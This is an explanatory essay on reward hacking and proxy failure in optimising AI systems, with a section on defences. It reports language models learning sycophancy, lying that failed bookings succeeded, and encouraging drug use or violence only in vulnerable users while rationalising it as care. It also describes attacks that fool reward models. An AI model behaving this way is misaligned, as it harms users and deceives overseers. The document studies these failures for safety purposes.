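The gibberish is useless to any reader, but many exploits produce ordinary language. Length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward in three settings. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from the usual training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training on a reward model still doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method greatly improved quality with answers of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was mostly unnecessary.

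A reward model can also learn to reward agreement if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training with a KL penalty makes agreement more common whenever agreeable answers have above-average rewards. Luo and colleagues applied the same rule to drawers. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. On benchmark data sets, agreeable answers had above-average rewards for "a nontrivial fraction of prompts".

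Other readable exploits are more idiosyncratic, such as the elaborate wrong solutions and the empty opening sentence from the mathematics experiments. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

A KL penalty deters gibberish far more than it deters padding. It subtracts a fixed number of points from the reward for every nat that the policy moves from the original model. Suppose the original model would write each token of a 2,048-token piece of gibberish with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy that wrote only that text would have moved about 18,900 nats. At 0.01 points per nat, it would lose 189 points to the penalty but gain only the 26 by which gibberish beat GPT-5. Now suppose one in a hundred of the original model's answers is very long. A policy that wrote only such answers would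 have moved 4.6 nats and would lose 0.05 points, so padding is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than that.

This fits the evidence, since length and flattery arise in ordinary training, which usually includes a KL penalty, while the gibberish came from a deliberate search without one. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise describes nonsensical text as a result of exploiting a reward model's flaws, and the penalty as a way to reduce it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without any penalty, the best policy always produces the single highest-scoring text, even if it is unreadable.

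Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, and some developers leave it out. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, omits it because the model is expected to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which is not possible for happiness.

Keeping a policy close to ordinary language also makes its remaining exploits harder to judge. Anyone can see that a page of programming terms is a bad answer, but people will disagree about a warm "yes" to someone who asks whether leaving their job will make them happy. Some will consider it kind and helpful, and others will call it flattery.

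## What deployed systems show

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its answers were too flattering. This can happen when a learned evaluator wrongly predicts how people would rate an answer and training exploits the error. It can also happen when the evaluator predicts ratings correctly but people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. The second case is an ordinary proxy failure, which even a perfectly accurate evaluator would not prevent. Companies rarely publish enough detail to show which happened.

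### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

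An invented example shows how an extra signal could change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If feedback makes up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, even though the individual scores are the same. The two answers tie when feedback makes up 37.5% of the total, and the flattering answer wins at any higher share.

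OpenAI's pre-launch test results mostly looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users liked the update. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to reward, so the test was a poor substitute for a gold score. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

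OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

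The rollback undid every change at once, so it is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but not that the thumbs signal did. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not say how it turned the ratings into a reward. New answers have no ratings yet, so it presumably trained a model to predict them, and that model would be an evaluator in the sense used here. But the real users in the A/B test also liked the update, which suggests that any such model predicted approval fairly well. On this evidence, the case looks more like ordinary proxy failure than like an optimiser exploiting an evaluator's mistakes.

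### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the suspected cause on its own in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users played by language models, which also rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

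In the first experiments, every simulated user gave good ratings to some kind of harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage people who were tempted by drugs or violence, to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and to agree with political views, however extreme. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by changing them so that only some users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice.

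A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose that 70% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones approve of appropriate advice, while 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones approve of harmful encouragement. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone appropriate advice earns 69.2% approval, and encouraging everyone earns 21.4%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest appropriate advice earns 70.4%. A developer who watched the average would see a gain of about one percentage point.

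Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it began steering people away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

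When researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Still, a developer who read it could easily mistake a chatbot that maximises approval for one that cares about people.

This is strong evidence that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, because the researchers controlled the ratings and compared the same model before and after training. They also saw similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so the study cannot show how many real people would reward it. The study is also, by design, a case of ordinary proxy failure. A simulated user has no approval apart from its rating, so the rating can't be a mistaken prediction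 of that approval.

### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

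In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got more thumbs-ups than average. Some people in the study later regretted following Claude's advice. For example, some sent messages that Claude had drafted and afterwards felt the words were not their own. A thumbs-up records what a person thinks at the time, so it would not capture this kind of regret.

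Sharma and colleagues also used artificial prompts to directly test an evaluator, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. This is closer to the argument about happiness detectors, since the evaluator gave high scores to answers that its training should have taught it to avoid.

This does not show that training on ratings made Claude behave this way. Risky conversations are more common on personal subjects such as relationships, and the subject may itself affect how people rate a conversation. Risky conversations also became more common among rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, but the researchers warn that they cannot attribute the rise to any particular model. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. The researchers also acknowledge that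 some people simply want to defer to a machine. Whether that is bad for them depends partly on what one thinks a good life requires.

### A reward for being nerdy

A less serious case fits the mechanism better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. It later found that 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

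OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward signal for a playful, nerdy style. In an audit, OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal tended to score the answers with creature words higher. The intended concept was vague, and training amplified a bias in the reward signal that nobody had planned. The rule from the robot experiments also predicts this, because answers that mentioned goblins had above-average rewards.

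The audit leaves some doubt about whether the evaluator was wrong, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways and so partly deserve the higher reward. Scoring the same answers with and without the word "goblin" would be a better test. OpenAI has not said whether the reward signal came from a model trained on examples or from a language model following written instructions.

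The habit then spread beyond the personality that the reward applied to. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers as training examples reinforced the habit. OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward signal in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same habit.

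### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being (GBH, 2018). He therefore told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content (Fortune, 2018). In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed. He also promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting, so the company expected some attempts to exploit the measure.

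*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the measure from internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected, but an angry comment could earn as much as a kind one. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all 16,000 comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes before any adjustment.

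Publishers and political parties learned what the ranking rewarded. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

These reports come from people with their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% when it complained to Facebook about the change, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negativity. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. That increase covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so it began before the ranking change, and the clashes are an obvious alternative cause.

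Facebook's own tests are better evidence. The ranking favoured posts that were likely to attract shares or comments as people reshared them. When the company reduced this effect for political and health posts, less false content spread. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the reduction widely if it would materially lower meaningful social interactions, the measure the ranking was meant to raise. According to one internal memo, the 2018 ranking change also had benefits, since posts from close connections were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz judge that the harm from favouring reshares and comments outweighed these benefits.

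In 2017 Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the reasoning was that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger response. A staff member warned at the time that this might promote controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so love had far more influence overall. This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook favoured anger in general. But a post's rank depends on its own reactions, so a post that provoked mostly anger still gained from the extra weight.

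In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking from leaked documents and noted that researchers still disagree about how social media affects well-being. He was answering a series of articles and gave no evidence about this ranking change. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

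This is ordinary proxy failure, whatever the size of the harm. Facebook used learned models to predict interactions, and those predictions may have been accurate. The mistake was in the points, which people had chosen by hand. More data would not have corrected it, because every argument under a divisive post would have been further evidence that the post produces comments. The causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law describe the case well, since publishers changed what they wrote to raise the score.

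### Engagement and stated preferences

The Facebook documents don't show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from the accounts people chose to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separated the two on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

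Political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the feed of recent tweets, and made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users rated the engagement feed's tweets as slightly more worth seeing overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets as less worth seeing, by 0.18. If ratings followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a random tweet from the engagement feed to one from the recent feed about 52% of the time, or 45% for political tweets. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

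The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility between political groups, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed like this might please people more while reinforcing what they already believe. What people say they want is therefore another proxy, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it is better than engagement.

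This comparison is more reliable than the Facebook reports because each user judged both feeds at the same time. It covers only a short period, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The third feed was also drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them already selected for engagement. Over a longer period, the ranking influences whom people follow and what others write, so the recent feed is not completely independent of it.

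### Failures that nobody reports

The flattery, mentions of goblins and political insults that these products gave their evaluators are all common in ordinary writing, unlike the coloured dots or gibberish that researchers found by searching without restrictions. The evaluators' training data probably included many similar examples, so these cases are weak evidence of how evaluators behave far from that data. They are even weaker evidence about confidence, since neither OpenAI nor Facebook gave figures for its models' confidence.

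These cases are also a poor guide to how often optimisation goes wrong. A company has little reason to publish an investigation of an update that worked, and outsiders learned about Facebook's ranking largely from leaked documents. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year and withdrew one of them within days.

Errors in disputed cases are especially likely to go unreported. OpenAI investigated the goblins after users complained and employees kept noticing them, but it acknowledges that some people found them delightful. When users are divided, a company can easily dismiss the complaints as a matter of taste.

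## Tests of ways to make the evaluator more reliable

An evaluator would be safer to optimise against if it gave high scores only to inputs that its training examples clearly cover. Researchers have tried several ways to achieve this, including making the evaluator decline to score difficult cases and training it on inputs that earlier versions misclassified. Most of the successes have been on inputs with an undisputed correct label, such as random noise.

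### Accepting only typical instances

Taylor and colleagues suggested that, to keep a machine from making extremely tiny screwdrivers, it should learn a conservative concept, one that accepts typical, unambiguous instances and rejects strange edge cases. The narrowest possible rule would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, and the machine could never make an acceptable one because it cannot copy any of those to the precision of the scans.

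Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the choice with numbers. If someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not, at least four rules fit these labels.

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Largest number it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | No limit | None |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
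| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

A search for the largest instance can go on forever under the first rule, but under the other three it stops at 19, which the person has already approved.

With a conservative concept, developers would not have to foresee every way an instance could go wrong. Arbital's example is a machine that learns to make burritos. Training it on a burrito that contains botulinum toxin and is labelled "not a burrito" may not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding a second example with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would exclude all three poisons because none of the good burritos in the training examples contained them.

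It is much less clear how to build a more reliable evaluator. Taylor and colleagues considered training a critic to reject anything it can tell apart from the examples, but it might reject a good screwdriver because the paint is a slightly different shade. They also considered comparing objects only on their most important features, but the network that extracts those features could also have adversarial examples. A commenter on the Arbital article asked whether a heavy penalty for false positives would be enough. That penalty would apply only to mistakes on labelled examples. If it simply raises the score needed for acceptance, the highest-scoring inputs will still pass, including those that best fool the evaluator.

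Applied to smiles, a conservative concept might accept only the smiles of living humans who are feeling pleasure. According to Arbital, a machine that also planned conservatively might produce those smiles with existing drugs such as heroin rather than invent new ones. The article describes this as closer to what people want than molecular smileys, but not a solution. Pleasure from drugs is familiar, so a rule against strange instances may allow it. Arbital also warns that a strong enough search could find dangerous instances that the rule counts as typical. Neither Arbital nor Taylor and colleagues tested the idea.

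### Asking when the surviving rules disagree

Taylor and colleagues suggested that a conservative concept could consist of the inputs that are unambiguously positive. A learner would then need to detect ambiguity. One way to do this is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as a game. Someone picks the true rule from a known list, and the learner receives inputs one at a time, choosing whether to answer or decline each one. If it answers and is wrong by more than a small margin, it loses immediately. If it declines, it sees a label for that input. It wins if it never makes an error larger than the margin and declines only a limited number of times.

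The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree. For example, it might have three rules for "happy": the person is smiling, the person feels more pleasure than pain, and the person approves of their life.

| Case | Smiling | Pleasure | Approval | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest enjoying a wedding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers "happy" |
| Cashier smiling through a miserable life | Yes | No | No | Asks |
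| Person on the bliss drug, unable to reflect | Yes | Yes | No | Asks |

If somebody labels the cashier "not happy", the smiling rule is eliminated. The pleasure and approval rules still disagree about the person on the drug, so the learner requests a label for that case too, which eliminates one of them. Each request eliminates at least one rule, so three rules need at most two requests and 1,000 rules at most 999, as long as the labels are consistent. This guarantee doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones, so it would hold even if an optimiser chose the inputs, whereas the usual guarantee about test accuracy would fail.

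The method's weakness is that it assumes the true rule is on the list, an assumption called realisability. Suppose the people supplying the labels think that happiness also requires engagement with life. Somebody on a milder drug might smile, feel good and approve of their life while taking no interest in anything. All three rules would classify this person as happy, so the learner would give the wrong answer without requesting a label. MIRI considers realisability unrealistic because the rules have to fit inside the learner, which is too small to contain the world. When Taylor and colleagues reviewed KWIK methods in 2016, efficient ones existed only for very simple lists, such as a small set of rules or linear rules with few features. One version tolerates some missing rules, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. If it doubled with each feature,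 30 features would require about a billion labels.

KWIK learning can represent disagreement, but this requires asking many people about the same case. In MIRI's version, the true answer for each input is the probability that a person would give it a positive label. If 40% of people would call the drugged person happy, the right answer is 40%, and a learner that said 99% would be wrong. But each question yields only one person's opinion, so estimating the 40% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 opinions on that one case.

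Concept extrapolation, which Aligned AI tested with HappyFaces, is meant to work without a list of rules written in advance. The algorithm searches unlabelled data for features that have stopped occurring together, builds a classifier for each, and lets a person choose between them. If the data contained only ordinary photographs, the algorithm would not offer the person a choice about the drug.

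### Training a classifier to be unsure about noise

Another approach is to let the classifier give an answer for every input but train it to have low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become almost certain far from their training data, tested two ways of doing this on images.

The first, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of every training batch with noise images. Some are training pictures with their pixels shuffled, the rest are random, and all are slightly blurred. The classifier learns from the labels of real pictures as usual. For noise images, training instead uses a penalty that grows with the classifier's confidence in its most probable class. This penalty is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

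The second, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), adds a search before each training step. It changes each pixel of the noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find the version that makes the classifier most confident, then applies the penalty to that version.

The table shows average confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The lowest possible confidence is 10%.

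| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same kind | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

CEDA would have looked completely successful if the researchers had tested it only on noise. A short search restored nearly all the false confidence, except on handwritten digits, where CEDA held up at 10.2%. ACET resisted the search on all four data sets, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. It also reduced confidence on adversarial examples, although its training included none.

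But neither method made any difference for pictures of classrooms, which belong to none of the ten classes, or for photographs from a similar collection with other classes. Training on noise makes a classifier less confident about noise and, to some extent, about pictures with a very different structure. The classifier still confidently labels unfamiliar photographs that look like the training photographs.

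ACET's protection also depended on the kind of noise. When Hein and colleagues brightened random images and clipped them to the valid range, the ACET classifier for house numbers gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of them, and the one for CIFAR-10 did so for 3.4%. Both rates are far lower than the 99.9% for ordinary training, but an optimiser has to find only one such image.

These methods need a supply of inputs that are known to belong to no class. Noise is an easy choice because a random pattern of pixels is not a picture of a dog. Training a happiness evaluator on noise images would teach it not to classify static as happy, but wouldn't help it judge the bliss drug.

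### A class for everything else

Rashid and colleagues gave the classifier an additional answer, "none of these". Earlier researchers had tried this, but the same theorem applies to an ordinary extra class, and a distant input may still fall into one of the original classes. Rashid and colleagues therefore calculated the extra class's score from the squares of the values in the network's last hidden layer, with only positive weights. The other scores grow only in proportion to those values, so the extra score eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues proved that confidence in the original classes then cannot approach 1 as an input grows, and that for ReLU networks the extra class eventually gets the highest score in almost every direction.

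This method can still leave a classifier very confident well beyond its training data, as the smile classifier from the section on proofs shows. That classifier gives "happy" a score of 2s and "not happy" a score of 0, where s is the strength of the smile and the training photographs stop at s = 2. Suppose the extra class has a score of 0.3s² − 4. At s = 10, the probability of "happy" falls to about 0.2%, as the theorem guarantees. But the extra class scores higher than "happy" only after s = 8.3. A search for the highest probability of "happy" would stop at about s = 4.2, twice as far out as any training photograph, where that probability is 99.9%. If a developer used the raw score for "happy" as a reward, the extra class would have no effect, because that score still rises without limit as s increases.

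Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of "none of these". They set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted 95% of genuine test pictures, then measured how many outside inputs it accepted. The new method accepted none of the noise moved 10,000 units away from the data, while a standard network accepted nearly all of it.

Less extreme inputs were harder to reject. When trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard network accepted an average of 77.2% of inputs across four collections of outside pictures and two kinds of noise, while the new method accepted 25.9%. An ordinary extra class, without the squared score, accepted 27.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the outside examples rather than the squared score. Rashid and colleagues did not search for inputs that the classifier would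 accept, so the experiments do not show how it would perform against an optimiser. They left training on adversarial examples for later work.

A developer could put disputed lives in the extra class, which might be the most accurate label for them. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it applies only to inputs very far from the training data, and a person on a drug is not that far from it. Somebody would have to collect the disputed cases and label them "none of these".

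### Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain

A Bayesian last layer lowers confidence without any outside examples. An ordinary network learns a single value for each weight, whereas the Bayesian version keeps a range of plausible values for the last layer's weights and averages the resulting predictions.

The smile classifier has a single weight, 2. Suppose the data leave this weight uncertain, with plausible values following a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At s = 2, averaging the predictions over these values gives a probability of about 93% for "happy", compared with 98.2% for the fixed weight. As s grows, the probability of "happy" approaches 100% for every positive weight and 0% for every negative one, so the average approaches the share of plausible weights that are positive, 97.7%. With a standard deviation of 2, it would approach 84%.

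So the confidence has a ceiling below 100%, which is lower when the data leave the weight more uncertain. But the ceiling may still be too high to warn anyone. According to Rashid and colleagues, Bayesian networks of this kind are not guaranteed to reach the ideal confidence far from the data, which is an even split between the classes. They add that a later extension fixes this but is built only for distant inputs, with performance on nearer ones a secondary concern. In the example, the average also rises with s until it levels off, so a search for the highest probability would go in the same direction as before, with less to gain at each step.

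A range of weights describes uncertainty about which rule fits the labels. If every labelled example of intense pleasure is also an example of happiness, more photographs of the same kind will narrow the range. The classifier will then become more confident about the drugged person without any new evidence about whether that person counts as happy.

### Several evaluators at once

Developers can also train several reward models, each with different starting weights or a different order of training data, and combine their scores. They can use the average, the average minus a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores, or the lowest score. They hope the models will be right about the same inputs and wrong about different ones.

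In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues reported gains from using ensembles of reward models. One of their methods subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members tend to share errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues likewise summarise this line of work as showing that ensembles slow the exploitation of reward models but do not prevent it.

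Using the lowest of several evaluators' scores doesn't protect against errors that all the evaluators share. In an invented example, genuinely happy lives score about 5, and each of three evaluators mistakenly gives about 10 to one input in 100. If an input gets 10, 1 and 2, the lowest score is 1 and the mistake does no harm. If it gets 10, 9.5 and 10, the lowest score is 9.5, so the input ranks above every happy life.

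When the errors are independent, all three evaluators overrate one input in a million. If half of each evaluator's errors come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the labels, all three overrate one input in 200. The table gives the chance that a random search will find at least one input that all three overrate.

| Inputs searched | One evaluator | Three, independent errors | Three, half of errors shared |
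|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | near certain | 63% | near certain |

Adding two evaluators lets the developer search 10,000 times as long if the evaluators' errors are independent, but only twice as long if they share errors. An optimiser that follows the combined score would also do better than random search, as in the 2014 experiment that evolved pictures using the average score of three image networks.

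Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and measured how well their disagreement predicted a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for answers from an ordinary language model and −0.70 for answers designed to make the two models disagree. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds noise to normal training and becomes useful mainly once the policy is already producing strange answers.

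For vague concepts, it matters why the evaluators disagree. Three evaluators trained on the same wedding and funeral photographs may all classify the drugged person as happy, simply because the photographs left out the same cases. A developer could instead train each evaluator on labels from a different group: hedonists, people who define happiness as life satisfaction, and people who defend the emotional state view. The evaluators' scores for the drug could then differ because the definitions differ, and a developer who used the lowest score would reject it. As far as these studies show, nobody has tried this. It would need labels on the disputed cases, because the three groups would label the weddings identically.

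### Training on found exploits

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to search for one model's mistakes, and then trained that model on what they found. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model (the attacker) to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. The attacker's reward is the target's score minus about ten times the second model's score. If both models score an answer at 1.5, the reward is −13.5. If the second model instead scores it at −2, the reward is 21.5.

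The attack worked well against three leading reward models. Human judges compared 50 pairs of answers for each method and confirmed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion, and 79% for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one accepted answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

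To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and marked the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, although their best performance was only slightly higher. The repair roughly tripled the computation needed. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another.

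After the repair, the score on RewardBench, an ordinary accuracy test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Held-out accuracy can fail to reveal improvements in robustness as well as weaknesses.

Some exploits will still get through. Adv-RM finds only mistakes that the second reward model does not share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2014 retraining test, the search was still finding new fooling images of digits after 15 rounds. A failed attack is also only limited evidence that a reward model is reliable, since Tiwari and colleagues found that a model could resist one kind of search and fail completely against another.

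Adv-RM needs no human labels, because it assumes that an answer is bad if it is unusual and the second model gives it a low score. This assumption is safe for gibberish, but applied to happiness it could mark down a contented hermit as readily as a molecular smiley. If the target model gave the bliss drug a high score and the second model gave it a low one, the method would label the drug a mistake, in effect using the second model's score to decide a question that philosophers dispute.

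### Changing the criteria during training

Some evaluators use a language model as a judge to score answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric. *Rubric Dropout* tries to make these scores harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The method adds almost no computation, because the judge grades every criterion anyway.

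Dropping criteria at random does not change which answers score higher on average. Suppose two answers each beat their competitors by 6 points, one through a single criterion worth 6 points and the other through six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 3 points on average. But the first answer's lead is 6 points half the time and zero otherwise, while the second's is between 2 and 4 points about 78% of the time. The paper suggests that this varying reward slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but presents this as an intuition that its experiments do not establish.

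In the base run on medical questions, which used no dropout, the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The table shows the effect of dropping about half the criteria for the largest model tested (8 billion parameters). Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medical, base | Medical, dropout | Science, base | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
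| Late gold score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria credited wrongly, late | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

"Credited wrongly" means that the training judge accepted a criterion and the gold judge, a stronger language model, rejected it. Dropout reduced the damage, especially on science questions, but most of it remained. With dropout, the gold score for science had fallen 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without it. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

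Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. The rest of the time, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement half the time. In the experiments, dropping similar criteria together raised gold scores further for every model size and on both subjects.

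A rubric for happiness might include pleasure, approval of one's life and engagement. Randomly dropping criteria could make a policy less likely to optimise for pleasure alone, since pleasure would not count at every step. But it could not correct a rubric whose weights made the bliss drug score higher than a good ordinary life, because the drug would still score higher on average.

### Small pixel changes and changes of meaning

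Adversarial training, the best-known form of training on failures, teaches image classifiers to keep giving the right label when someone changes the pixels slightly. *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this also helps when the content of the picture changes.

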